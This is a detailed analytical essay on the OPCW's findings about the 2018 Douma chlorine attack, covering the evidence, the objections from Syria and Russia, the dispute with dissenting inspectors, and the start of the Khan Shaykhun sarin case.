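In June 2018, some months after the mandate of an earlier UN–OPCW inquiry lapsed, the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties directed the secretariat to "identify the perpetrators of the use of chemical weapons" in Syria. Britain and 30 other states had proposed the decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Conference defeated five amendments and passed the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The task covered only attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already determined "use or likely use" and on which the earlier inquiry had not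 reported. The Director-General then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which later reported on Ltamenah. The team started work in June 2019, three months after the mission's report on Douma.

An attribution therefore needs a finding first. The team could not have taken up Douma if the mission had found no likely use of chemicals, and an error in the mission's finding could have carried over into the team's. The team reduced that risk by going back over the laboratory data and commissioning more tests. Its report, OPCW (2023), is firmer than the mission's on most points:

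| Question | Fact-Finding Mission, March 2019 | Attribution team, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Reasonable grounds to think so | Took this as a starting point and retested it |
| Which chemical? | One with reactive chlorine, likely chlorine gas | Chlorine gas |
| Where did it come from? | Possibly the two cylinders | The two cylinders |
| Who released it? | Outside its mandate | The Syrian air force |

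Both teams used the same standard of proof, reasonable grounds. The second team attributed responsibility because it had a different question to answer, not because it demanded stronger evidence.

### Access and samples

The team worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022 and never visited the site, because Syria did not answer its requests. It reviewed more than 19,000 files and 66 witness statements. It interviewed 27 of the witnesses itself and got the other 39 statements from the mission and other bodies. It also considered data on 70 samples, 68 of which the mission had gathered.

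The custody record is good for most of the samples. Syrian representatives watched the mission take its environmental samples in Douma and received portions of them. The secretariat sealed and coded the material and sent it with control samples to two laboratories that had passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. The team added a copper wire that had stayed in the OPCW's laboratory since May 2018, and a piece of concrete that a third party had picked up in the apartment block on 8 April. The team says it could reconstruct who held the concrete from that day until a laboratory received it on 24 July.

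The scene was less secure. Two weeks passed before the mission arrived, and both sides had access in that time. The last Jaysh al-Islam fighters left by 14 April, and Russian military police were guarding both buildings when the inspectors came. Photographs show that between 8 and 21 April someone turned the rooftop cylinder over, removed a wheel axle and most of the metal frame, and left some cloth behind. The team called these changes immaterial. This is reasonable for the evidence from gas absorbed into concrete and wood, and the photographs from 8 April recorded the cylinder's position before most of the changes.

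The cylinders no longer exist. Syria took them away in 2018, saying it was investigating who had used them, and never shared any results. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed them a month earlier. The team's experts had to rely on photographs, measurements and the metal parts the mission had collected.

### What the chlorine left behind

Chlorine gas reacts away within hours, so the laboratories looked for the compounds it forms with nearby materials. Substances in concrete, wood and fabric can react to form chlorinated phenols, which carry one to four chlorine atoms. Each added atom makes the next harder to attach. Bleach can attach three, but the team's chemist knew of no study in which it had attached a fourth. Chlorine gas can attach a fourth at high concentrations.

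Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound, tetrachlorophenol, in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint from the wall behind the bed in the empty building. The compound also occurs as an impurity in pentachlorophenol, an old wood preservative, but the samples contained no pentachlorophenol, and no known natural process would remove the preservative and leave the impurity.

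Wood samples provided a second test for chlorine gas, which produces both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride when it reacts with conifer wood. No other single chemical is known to produce both. Laboratories found both compounds in a water-tank support in the apartment block's basement and in the bed in the empty building.

One laboratory then exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again. The more a piece had already reacted, the less it would react this time. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. In the apartment block, the pieces with the smaller rise, and so the heavier earlier exposure, came from floor level, and the others came from about two metres up. Chlorine is two and a half times as heavy as air, so this pattern is expected. Debris from across the street contained only the one- and two-chlorine compounds, and a control sample from 20 metres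 away had no reportable amount of either.

Anyone faking this with bleach would have had to prepare solutions of several strengths, treat wood with acid and bleach in separate stages, and guess which objects inspectors would collect two weeks later. Scientists had not yet published the conifer result, so a forger would not have known to imitate it.

The evidence has two weak points. The only tetrachlorophenol in the apartment block was found in concrete that a third party had collected, so the claim of very high concentrations there depends partly on the sample with the least secure chain of custody. The conifer test was new, and other investigators had had little chance to find out when it fails. But the mission's own samples from the empty building contained both markers, and an error in the test for one would not explain the detection of the other.

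Chemical analysis cannot show who released the gas. A rebel who carried a full chlorine cylinder upstairs and opened the valve would have left the same compounds as a helicopter crew that dropped one.

### How the cylinders arrived

Each cylinder was about 1.4 metres long and 35 centimetres across, and had come with a steel frame fitted with three tail fins, wheels and lifting lugs. Similar frames had been found after earlier chlorine attacks in Syria. The cylinder on the apartment block lay with its nose in a hole of 66 by 50 centimetres. The steel bars in the concrete were bent inwards, and the cylinder's side was marked with the grid pattern of a wire mesh on the roof. Its valve had broken off. A video from about an hour after the attack shows the cylinder white, but by the next day it was yellow. The team thought the white was frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and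 chills the metal.

An expert in impacts calculated for the team that the cylinder at the apartment block hit at about 55 metres per second, with its nose 45 degrees below horizontal. The hole in the empty building measured 166 by 105 centimetres, so the cylinder there had come down almost flat. It needed to be falling at a minimum of 50 to 60 metres per second to break the roof. It had not damaged the bedroom floor, as it would have at 125 metres per second.

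Without air resistance, an object that falls from height *h* lands at speed *v* = √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a speed of 50 to 60 metres per second requires a fall of roughly 130 to 180 metres. The team's simulations, which included air resistance, gave heights of 140 to 250 metres. The speed that would have damaged the floor corresponded to a maximum height of about 1,000 metres. The tallest neighbouring building rose about 16 metres above the empty building's roof, and a fall from there gives a speed of 18 metres per second. The team also had replicas dropped from that height, and a cylinder landing flat did not break through the concrete.

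That rules out a drop from the building next door. A second expert simulated almost 80,000 falls to see whether a helicopter could account for both landings. In one pair of simulations, he released the cylinder from 175 metres with the same speed and spin, and changed only the starting angle. It landed flat when released at 101 degrees and nose first at 105 degrees. A single helicopter could therefore have dropped both cylinders. But a model this sensitive can fit almost any landing position, so it shows that the helicopter account is possible but gives little evidence that it is true. The speed of impact is better evidence because it excludes other explanations.

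The weakest part of the reconstruction is its explanation of how the cylinder ended up on the bed, which was not under the hole. The team's expert thought the cylinder could have hit the floor slowly, turned over and bounced. The team called this "conceivable" and argued that the cylinder was no less likely to end up on the bed than anywhere else in the room.

The team also considered whether rebels had fired the cylinders from the ground. Jaysh al-Islam had improvised mortars that could throw 800 kilograms. But a mortar shell has to fit its barrel closely, and the fins on these frames spread to 75 centimetres around a 35-centimetre body. The team found no trace of a rocket motor.

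An OPCW employee had judged in a leaked engineering assessment that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand. To do that, people would have had to carry each assembly up several flights of stairs under bombardment and find or make a suitable hole. The team put the weight at 297 kilograms, but that assumes a full cylinder, and an empty one would have been easier to move. The mesh pattern and the damage to the cylinders are stronger arguments against placement by hand.

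### Gas, symptoms and deaths

The team counted 43 people who died in the apartment block (7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls) and says it knows their names. More than a hundred patients reached the hospital, most with mild symptoms. No one died in the empty building, where the valve stayed almost intact and the gas leaked slowly.

Two groups of specialists separately modelled how chlorine would have spread from the roof of the apartment block. In their models, escape became almost impossible from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second floor after about a minute, and the gas reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes. The team estimated a concentration of at least 1,000 parts per million. Concentrations above 400 parts per million can kill within minutes.

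Many residents were sheltering in the basement. Local advice was to go upstairs in a chemical attack because the gases sink. The team thinks some people climbed towards the source without knowing it was above them. Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay", according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. Rescuers' accounts and photographs indicate that most of the bodies were on the first and second floors and on the stairs.

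The team gave 55 anonymised accounts to a toxicologist, who judged them consistent with a rapid release of a large dose of chlorine but noted that dust from the bombing could explain some of the milder cases. None of the symptoms is unique to chlorine. A few, such as contorted limbs, might suggest a nerve agent, but laboratories had found none in the blood samples, and seizures from lack of oxygen can cause the same symptoms.

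The condition of the bodies only partly rules out the possibility that someone killed these people elsewhere and brought them in. Videos show no wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel. Stiffness in the bodies that rescuers carried out early on 8 April meant that death had occurred no more than about 9 to 16 hours before. This rules out people who had died days earlier but not deaths on the afternoon of 7 April, so the team relies on its witnesses on this point.

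### The helicopters

Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40, just after sunset. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma from 17:40 to 19:04. At least five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters then circled over the city, one each at 19:10, 19:22 and 19:26 and two at 19:38. Five had left Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23. Dumayr is 32 kilometres away, a flight of about eight minutes at top speed. Observers recorded activity at that hour at only one of the seven airbases within range, Dumayr.

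Dumayr was also the base of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit with seven such helicopters at its disposal. The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter under the unit's control had dropped the cylinders.

Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria and had forces at Dumayr, so showing that a helicopter was used does not show that it was Syrian. The team wrote that it had received no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force was flying the aircraft over Douma, but that does not establish that Syria was flying them. The evidence for Syria is that the unit had its own helicopters there, and that the team had already blamed Syrian helicopters for dropping similar cylinders at Ltamenah and Saraqib. This is persuasive, but it depends on those earlier attributions.

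The team could not tell whether one helicopter had dropped both cylinders or two had dropped one each. Sources supplied a call sign, "Dika-427", but the time of the radio message did not fit. At least two sources said officers at Dumayr had discussed chlorine munitions that evening at the request of the unit's commander. The team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it, so it reached no conclusion about who gave the order.

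### What reasonable grounds permits

Reasonable grounds, which the team had compared to the standard for an arrest warrant, is the lowest of three common standards of proof and lets an investigator name a suspect. The next, *balance of probabilities*, requires that a claim be more likely true than false, and civil courts in many countries use it to award damages. The highest, *beyond reasonable doubt*, requires evidence that leaves no sensible alternative, and criminal courts use it to convict. When one state accuses another of something as grave as genocide, the International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence.

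The difference matters more when a conclusion has several steps. The attribution at Douma has four: someone released chlorine gas, it came from the cylinders, an aircraft dropped them, and the aircraft was Syrian. The team did not use numerical probabilities, but if each step were, for illustration, 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That would be enough for an arrest warrant or a civil judgment, but not for a conviction.

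The team's evidence is similarly uneven. Several independent kinds of sample show that someone released chlorine gas, and that finding might meet a stricter standard of proof. The evidence for the helicopter's nationality is weaker, and the evidence on the chain of command did not meet even the "reasonable grounds" standard.

A technical body's standard of proof does not bind the political body that acts on its findings. In its July 2020 decision on Ltamenah, as HSToday reported it, the Executive Council first recalled that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons. It then stated, without that qualification, that the use of those weapons "establishes" that Syria had failed to declare them all. The Council may act on less than certainty, since a treaty would otherwise be hard to enforce, but anyone who quotes only the second statement will think the inspectors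 were surer than they were.

### The objection to the mandate

In March 2023, Syria called the attribution team illegitimate, arguing that the June 2018 decision contradicted the treaty, was political, and had the support of only 82 of 193 member states (Atieh, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*). Russia took the same view in 2022, telling the secretariat that the Conference had exceeded its powers and that the treaty's duty to cooperate therefore did not apply to the team's requests.

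The complaint about the vote count is weak. Decisions of this kind need two-thirds of the votes cast, and this one received 82 of 106, or 77 per cent. Syria had accepted that rule when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The legal complaint is more serious. The decision relies on articles that let the Conference oversee the treaty, review compliance and decide any matter within its scope. It also cites a paragraph of the Verification Annex that requires inspectors to report any information they come across about a weapon's origin. Supporters can argue that the Conference only asked the secretariat to look for such information deliberately. Opponents can reply that reporting what turns up during an inspection is very different from having a permanent team look for culprits. No court has settled the point, so the objection remains arguable.

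The objection that the investigators lacked proper authority has no bearing on whether a helicopter dropped the cylinders, because investigators without authority can still be right. It also doesn't affect the mission's finding that someone used chlorine, since the mission worked under older decisions of the Executive Council. And it gives Syria only a partial excuse for refusing access, because Security Council resolution 2118 of 2013 separately obliged Syria to cooperate with the OPCW.

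### The objection to the samples

Atieh said that the team had used samples without saying where they came from, how they were transported or who held them. He asked in particular about the two samples the team had added. Syria had complained in 2019 that the mission collected biomedical samples without Syrian experts, and the OPCW's *Response of the Technical Secretariat to Note Verbale No. 9* (2019) quotes that complaint.

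This is wrong as a description of all 70 samples, because Syrian officials were present when the mission took its samples in Douma and kept portions that Syria could test. It is fair about some of the other samples. The public report does not name the person who collected the concrete or show the custody record. The mission also gathered or received some samples in a neighbouring country, with no Syrian observers present. The team's case for chlorine gas would hold without any of these samples, but its claim about the concentration under the rooftop cylinder would be weaker.

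Atieh also argued that nobody had established why the victims died. He cited the mission's statement that it could not link the deaths precisely to a particular chemical, and concluded that "their death is not linked to chlorine gas". That does not follow, because failing to identify the chemical does not rule out chlorine. Governments made the same mistake about Iraq, in the opposite direction. But he was right that the team cites no examination of the bodies. It inferred the cause of death from videos, witnesses and models, which would probably not be enough in a murder trial.

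### The claim of staging

"Staging" covers two accusations. One is that there was no chlorine attack, and that rebels or rescuers faked the evidence with bleach and actors. The other is that they released real chlorine and blamed the government. The chemical results count heavily against the first accusation but not at all against the second.

In April 2018 a Russian general said that a survey of witnesses, samples and sites had not shown any use of poison. When the mission reported in March 2019, Russia said that the White Helmets, a group of Syrian volunteer rescuers, had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). Two months later, Russia told the United Nations that it did not dispute that the cylinders might have contained chlorine. Atieh went further, apparently without realising it, and conceded that one of them did. He argued that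 this cylinder had not fallen from the air because OPCW experts later found it still 30 per cent full of chlorine. That finding agrees with the team's account of a slow leak through an almost intact valve, and it leaves little need for bleach as an explanation.

Critics outside the two governments had a better complaint. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the 2019 report attributed everything to a chemical attack without considering a competing explanation. The team did consider whether the scene was staged. It looked for photographs, intercepts or witnesses that would support staging and asked Syria and Russia for evidence, but received none. As with the empty searches in Iraq, this lack of evidence counts for less if the team had little chance of finding any. The team could not visit Douma, and some witnesses faced threats, so the physical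 damage is stronger evidence than the failed search.

Atieh's other points concern details of the scene:

- **TNT in the crater.** The mission's sample from the edge of the roof hole contained traces of substances used to make TNT, which Atieh called "conclusive evidence" of an old explosion. The team answered that the fragment marks on the walls did not fit an explosion at the hole, but its public report does not discuss the traces. They are weak evidence in a city that had been under bombardment for weeks. Still, the team should have explained them.
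- **The undamaged bedroom.** He found it absurd that a heavy cylinder could break a concrete roof and then come to rest on a bed, leaving glassware beside it intact. The team replied that the roof had taken most of its speed. That makes a gentle landing possible, but the bounce remains a conjecture.
- **The victims' movements.** He thought that people would have run outside. The team's account of bombing in the streets and advice to climb explains why many did not.
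- **The lack of a motive.** Syria and Russia had said that chemical weapons would be useless to a government that was winning. People with knowledge of the surrender talks told the team that pressure on civilians after the attack helped to persuade Jaysh al-Islam to give up.

Russia and Syria's best argument is that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns so that rebels could not shoot them down. The team calculated that a cylinder dropped from that height would have gone through the roof and damaged the bedroom floor. If the helicopters never flew lower, they did not drop the cylinder found in the empty building.

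The team answers that this night was an exception because it was dark, many aircraft were in the air, and an anti-aircraft missile system that Jaysh al-Islam had captured was reportedly out of use. Atieh replied that the rebels had other heavy weapons. In its report on Ltamenah, the team had also suggested that helicopters flying by day would be safer at about 4,000 metres. It inferred the helicopter's height at Douma from the damage, without a direct measurement. The team asked Syria and Russia for information, but neither provided any official flight data, which could have been used to check the inference.

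## Disagreement among the inspectors

Ian Henderson, a South African engineer who first joined the OPCW in 1997, wrote the leaked assessment of the Douma cylinders. It appeared online in May 2019, about ten weeks after the Fact-Finding Mission's final report. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, had separately objected to how the organisation wrote up the evidence. WikiLeaks then published drafts and emails, Russia raised the dispute at the UN in New York, and the OPCW investigated both men for breaking its secrecy rules.

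The dispute involved four separate issues, though people on both sides argued as if one answer would settle them all. Inspectors disagreed about what the evidence meant, which is ordinary scientific dissent. Managers may have suppressed that dissent, meaning they kept it out of the reports for reasons other than its quality. Someone broke confidentiality by passing documents to outsiders. And the finding itself may have been wrong. None of these implies any of the others. For example, an inspector can leak a mistaken calculation, and managers can suppress an objection that would have failed anyway.

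### Henderson's assessment

In April 2018 Henderson was at the OPCW's command post in Damascus and helped the mission. He visited the hospital and the empty building where a cylinder lay on the bed, took measurements there, and later helped seal both cylinders. But the OPCW maintained that he had never belonged to the mission. Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW (2020) objected that an official notification of 27 April 2018 had added his name to the team. His status matters somewhat to whether the OPCW mission had to consider his work, but it doesn't affect whether his calculations were right.

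Accounts differ on how Henderson came to write the assessment. In a memo to Arias, the Director-General, he said he had been assigned the ballistics of the cylinders as the best-qualified person, was then excluded "for reasons not made clear", and finished the job anyway. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), his task was to list the data on the cylinders and work out what further studies would require. In July 2018 he approached engineering companies without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop. From August he worked with university professors and led them to believe that the organisation had engaged them. In September he got written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction.

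The mission had meanwhile consulted three experts of its own, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who concluded that falling cylinders could have caused the damage. Henderson submitted his assessment on 27 February 2019, two days before the mission published. After comparing the damage with simulated impacts, he concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" (quoted in LobeLog's *Did Assad Really Use Chemical Weapons in Douma?*). The professors' report covered the cylinder at only one of the two buildings, but Henderson drew a conclusion about both.

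The experts said that a fall was possible, and Henderson said that placement by hand was more likely. Both could be true. Only a direct comparison of the two explanations could show which was better, and the mission had not published one, as critics complained.

On about 13 May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who disputed accounts of the Syrian chemical attacks, put the assessment on its website. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building. The OPCW said his suggestion that the cylinders had been placed by hand "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had therefore agreed to pass the assessment to the new attribution team.

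That explanation is the weakest part of the OPCW's defence. The mission had just published its experts' opinion that the cylinders could have fallen, and a mandate that excluded Henderson's conclusion should have excluded that opinion too. Signs that the cylinders were placed by hand pointed to the rebels, but signs that they were dropped from the air also pointed to a culprit, the government, because the rebels had no aircraft, as al-bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* notes.

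### From the first draft to the final report

Whelan's quarrel with the organisation began earlier. He had travelled to Syria with the mission but stayed in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for work in the field. In June 2018 he wrote most of the first draft of an interim report. Managers produced a second draft, and the mission's leader, Sami Barrek, cut the text again before the OPCW published it on 6 July. Both drafts later leaked, so it is possible to follow the main claims through four versions:

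| | First draft, June 2018 | Managers' draft, June 2018 | Interim report, July 2018 | Final report, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical traces | Contact with something containing reactive chlorine; exact chemical unknown | "High levels" of chlorinated compounds | Chlorinated compounds present; levels not given | Reactive chlorine; likely chlorine gas |
| Cylinders as the source | Might be; not enough evidence | Likely | Needs expert study | Possible |
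| Victims' symptoms | Some do not fit chlorine | "Mixed reports" of chemicals, without comment | Left for later work | Cannot be tied to a specific chemical |

On 22 June Whelan wrote to Robert Fairweather, the Director-General's chief of cabinet, to express his "gravest concern" at how much the managers' new draft misrepresented the facts (Closer Look On Syria, *Leaked OPCW email*, 2018). He had good grounds, because the laboratories had mostly measured a few parts per billion, which is hard to describe as high, and nobody had yet shown that the cylinders were the likely source.

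The protest at least partly worked. The OPCW never published the claims about high levels and a likely source, and the final report adopted Whelan's more cautious wording on both. *Leaked OPCW documents*, a comparison of the texts by al-bab, a website critical of the dissenters, found that much of what the managers cut in June came back in the final report. Not all the cuts favoured the case for an attack. The managers removed a passage linking chlorine to the cylinder on the bed and another on how gas from the roof could have spread down the stairwell. Only the first was later restored.

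The first draft was also less favourable to the dissenters than some of them suggested. The OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), as the draft was called, offers two possible explanations for the mismatch between chlorine and the symptoms, which are that some other toxic chemical had gone undetected or that the deaths had nothing to do with chemicals. The team wrote that it did not have enough evidence to choose between them. Before the draft leaked, however, Whelan's supporters had reported him as saying that it described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". The team also could not explain why the cylinders were so lightly damaged, and it asked for specialists to study them, which the mission later arranged.

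A second argument broke out the day before publication. Barrek deleted a sentence about the concentrations of the chlorinated compounds, and an inspector asked whether he was doing so "against the recommendations of the team". Barrek replied that most of the team supported him and that he could decide alone if necessary. A colleague who tried to mediate called it "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical" and thought that either choice would mislead someone. Readers might take the traces as proof of an attack if the report gave no figures, but might dismiss them if they saw the word "trace".

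The concentrations matter only in comparison with normal background levels. Whelan (2026) says that the levels of trichlorophenol, one of the compounds, were no different from those expected in the natural environment. But his draft had called the chlorinated compounds "not naturally present in the environment". He may have learned more since then, but al-bab found that he had supplied no figures, and the attribution team's control sample is evidence against his claim.

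### The toxicologists' opinion

The dissenters' strongest scientific complaint concerns a June 2018 meeting in Germany, where Whelan and two colleagues consulted military toxicologists about the videos and witness accounts. *‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026), an article that takes the dissenters' side, reports that the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The victims had apparently collapsed at once in the middle of rooms, without escaping, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. According to the head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time, the toxicologists also raised the possibility of a staged attack.

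The first draft included the experts' doubts. The final report mentions neither their opinion nor the trip. Its wording on the symptoms is cautious, but a reader would not learn from it that the experts had specifically rejected chlorine as the cause.

Whelan left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. In March and April 2019 he wrote to Arias about the omission and asked for a meeting. Arias replied in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. By Whelan's account, the reply did not address his complaint. When Whelan contacted two former colleagues in August, the chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

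The omission and the refusal to discuss it with him are therefore well established, but the motive is not. Managers might have left the opinion out because it embarrassed them, or because they thought later work had superseded it. They have not said which, and an organisation that withholds an expert opinion without giving a reason has little ground to complain when people suspect bad motives.

### The leaks and the meeting in New York

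In October 2019 Whelan, under the name "Alex", presented his case in Brussels to a panel that the Courage Foundation had invited. The foundation supports whistleblowers and has close links to WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks published the June 2018 email on 23 November and more documents over the following weeks.

Russia then called an Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting of Security Council members outside the Council's official proceedings, on 20 January 2020. *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020) quotes the researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, who thought Moscow had made little headway among the specialists at the OPCW and wanted an audience that knew less about the investigation. In his statement to the meeting, Henderson suggested that there might have been no chemical attack at all. This went well beyond his assessment, which dealt only with how the cylinders had arrived.

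He made two other claims that deserve more attention. One was that only one member of the core team that wrote the final report, a paramedic, had gone to Douma. The OPCW did not address this when Syria asked about it. The lack of first-hand experience would be a serious loss if the team had needed to interpret the scene, but it matters less for laboratory data, which a chemist can read anywhere. Whelan himself had drafted his report without visiting Douma.

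The other claim was that three American officials had briefed the team on 5 July 2018, the day before the interim report came out, on evidence that supposedly proved the attack. The OPCW replied that its Executive Council had asked member states to share what they knew with the mission. That explains why such a meeting was allowed, but it doesn't show that the meeting was wise, since the United States had already bombed Syria over Douma. Still, the interim report did not conclude that there had been an attack, which makes it unlikely that any American pressure on that report succeeded.

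### The confidentiality investigation

The OPCW published the results of its leak investigation on 6 February 2020. Outside investigators working under the Deputy Director-General had interviewed 29 people. They found that Henderson, whom the report calls Inspector A, had given the professors a USB drive containing information in the OPCW's most sensitive category, "Highly Protected". He had also used a personal email account and shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. They found that Whelan, Inspector B, had kept discussing protected information with staff after he left. According to the report, both men refused to cooperate.

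The investigators did not establish who had leaked the assessment to the Working Group. They wrote that there was insufficient evidence against either man.

The report also gives the OPCW's best argument on the substance, which is that neither Henderson nor Whelan knew what the final conclusion was based on. Henderson had played "a minor supporting role" and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the three experts' assessments. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report and left soon afterwards, and the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months that followed.

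This argument is good on the cylinders, because the experts did not start work until late 2018, but it is weaker on the symptoms. By al-bab's count, the final report's narrative of events added only five witnesses to those in Whelan's draft, and the videos that had troubled the toxicologists were the same. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Henderson complained that managers had shut him out and the OPCW answered that he had not seen everything.

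Arias went further than the investigators could when he presented their report to member states and called the two inspectors' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The investigation partly supports "uninformed". But the OPCW later told Syria that the inquiry's scope "was not to assess the content of the information", so it gave Arias no new reason to call the conclusions wrong. For that he had to rely on the mission's own report, which the inspectors disputed.

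### The tribunal's ruling

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him 20,000 euros in moral damages, plus 2,000 in costs. He had asked for 350,000, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026).

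The judges ruled that the OPCW had not properly told Whelan what the charges were and had denied him due process. They did not rule on what happened at Douma. Even Almassian, who regards the judgment as a political blow to the OPCW, concedes this in *Whistleblower Vindicated*. The flawed procedure also does not show that Whelan had kept the confidentiality rules. The case concerned only Whelan, not Henderson's dealings with the professors.

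The papers in the case reveal more about the science than the ruling does. When the OPCW accused Whelan of mishandling secrets, it stated that the toxicologists' information was Highly Protected and "was not included in the Final Report". Whelan treats this as a confession that the OPCW withheld critical evidence. The statement confirms the omission, which the leaked drafts had already made fairly clear, but it does not show that the toxicologists were right.

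### Weighing an internal objection

Outsiders who cannot judge the engineering or the toxicology can start by asking whether the dissenters saw all the evidence. Henderson had measured one of the scenes himself, which the mission's experts had not, but he lacked their calculations. Whelan knew the evidence well up to August 2018 and had no access to it after that. Their ignorance of later work makes their opinions about the final conclusion less valuable, but it does not weaken Whelan's narrower claim that the report left out an expert opinion, because he was in the room when the experts gave it.

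It also helps to check whether anyone has answered the objection itself in writing. The final report in effect answered Whelan's complaints about wording by changing it. Henderson waited almost four years for an answer, until 2023, when the attribution team tested the hypothesis of manual placement and rejected it. The German toxicologists have had only a partial reply. The attribution team's toxicologist reached a different view, but Maté points out that this expert worked from written accounts and did not address the foaming visible in the videos. A rule requiring managers to answer dissent in writing would have exposed that gap much sooner, and an AI agreement could include one from the start.

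Outsiders mostly cannot rerun either side's calculations about Douma. Henderson's assessment is 15 pages long and relies on professors whose full report is not public. The mission's experts are anonymous. Syria asked the OPCW to circulate their reports with the names removed, and the OPCW's reply did not take up the request. Henderson had relied partly on the size of the cylinder relative to the hole in the empty building's roof. Anyone can check those dimensions using digital models of both sites published by Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, but the models are not enough to repeat either side's simulations of the impact.

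Removing the disputed evidence shows which conclusions depend on it. In March 2019, the OPCW's chemical evidence pointed to reactive chlorine, a term that also covers bleach. Its conclusion that the substance was "likely chlorine gas" depended partly on the cylinders, the witnesses and the symptoms, and would have been harder to defend without them. By 2023, the attribution team had chemical evidence for the gas that did not depend on how the cylinders arrived or how the victims looked. If Henderson was right, the case against the Syrian air force fails, but the finding that someone released chlorine still stands. If the German toxicologists were right, something other than chlorine killed the people in the apartment block, but the traces in its wood and concrete still need explaining.

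## When findings are dismissed: Syria from 2017 to 2026

Henderson and Whelan raised objections that other experts could check, and the OPCW eventually answered some of them. A government that rejects a finding may also have checkable objections, or it may be rejecting a conclusion it would never have accepted. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because a government that has made up its mind will usually still point to flaws in the evidence. Russia and Syria rejected one attribution after another for years. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new Syrian government has given inspectors access.

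### What counts as dismissal

A government that dismisses a finding would reject it however strong the evidence, whereas better evidence could end a reasoned disagreement.

A government can also decline to punish a violation without dismissing the finding. A permanent member of the Security Council could accept that Syria had used sarin and still veto sanctions because it thought they would mostly hurt civilians. Or a government may believe a finding and decide that the drawbacks of acting are too great. The Jerusalem Post's *Syria moves to eliminate Assad regime's chemical weapons legacy* reports that the United States and Britain held back from air strikes after sarin rockets killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013. That may have been a mistake, but both governments openly blamed Assad. It would have been dismissal if they had believed he was responsible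 but claimed to doubt it to avoid having to respond.

The distinction affects how much weight outsiders should give a rejection. Suppose that 80 of every 100 findings are sound. A government that rejects a tenth of the sound findings and nine-tenths of the unsound ones will reject 26, of which only 8 are sound, so its rejection is a serious warning that a finding may be wrong. A government that rejects nine-tenths of the sound findings and all of the unsound ones will reject 92, of which 72 are sound. Its arguments may still be good, but the fact that it objects is almost no evidence that a finding is wrong.

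Nobody can observe directly what a government would have done with better evidence. Its behaviour gives some clues:

1. Has it said what evidence would satisfy it?
2. Has it helped investigators to get that evidence, or at least let them?
3. Does it accept findings that suit it when the evidence is no better?
4. When investigators answer an objection, does it concede the point?

One bad answer proves little, since governments can be clumsy or badly advised.

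### The sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun

In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, an inquiry run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. According to SIPRI, the inquiry later blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and a non-state group for two.

The last attack the inquiry attributed to the government took place early on 4 April 2017, five days after Ltamenah, when sarin spread from a crater in a road in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The Fact-Finding Mission identified about 100 dead. The United States fired cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase three days after the attack, before the inquiry had reported. In October the inquiry's three-member panel wrote that it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, in a report annexed to the United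 Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017).

Syria did not deny that there was sarin in the crater, but told the inquiry that someone had staged the attack by placing a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kilograms of explosive. Forensic institutes and two explosives experts studied photographs and videos of the crater, which was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep. They thought such a charge would have done far more damage nearby. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes. The crater looked more like one made by a heavy object hitting the road at high speed with a small explosive charge, and one expert suggested a bomb of 300 to 450 kilograms.

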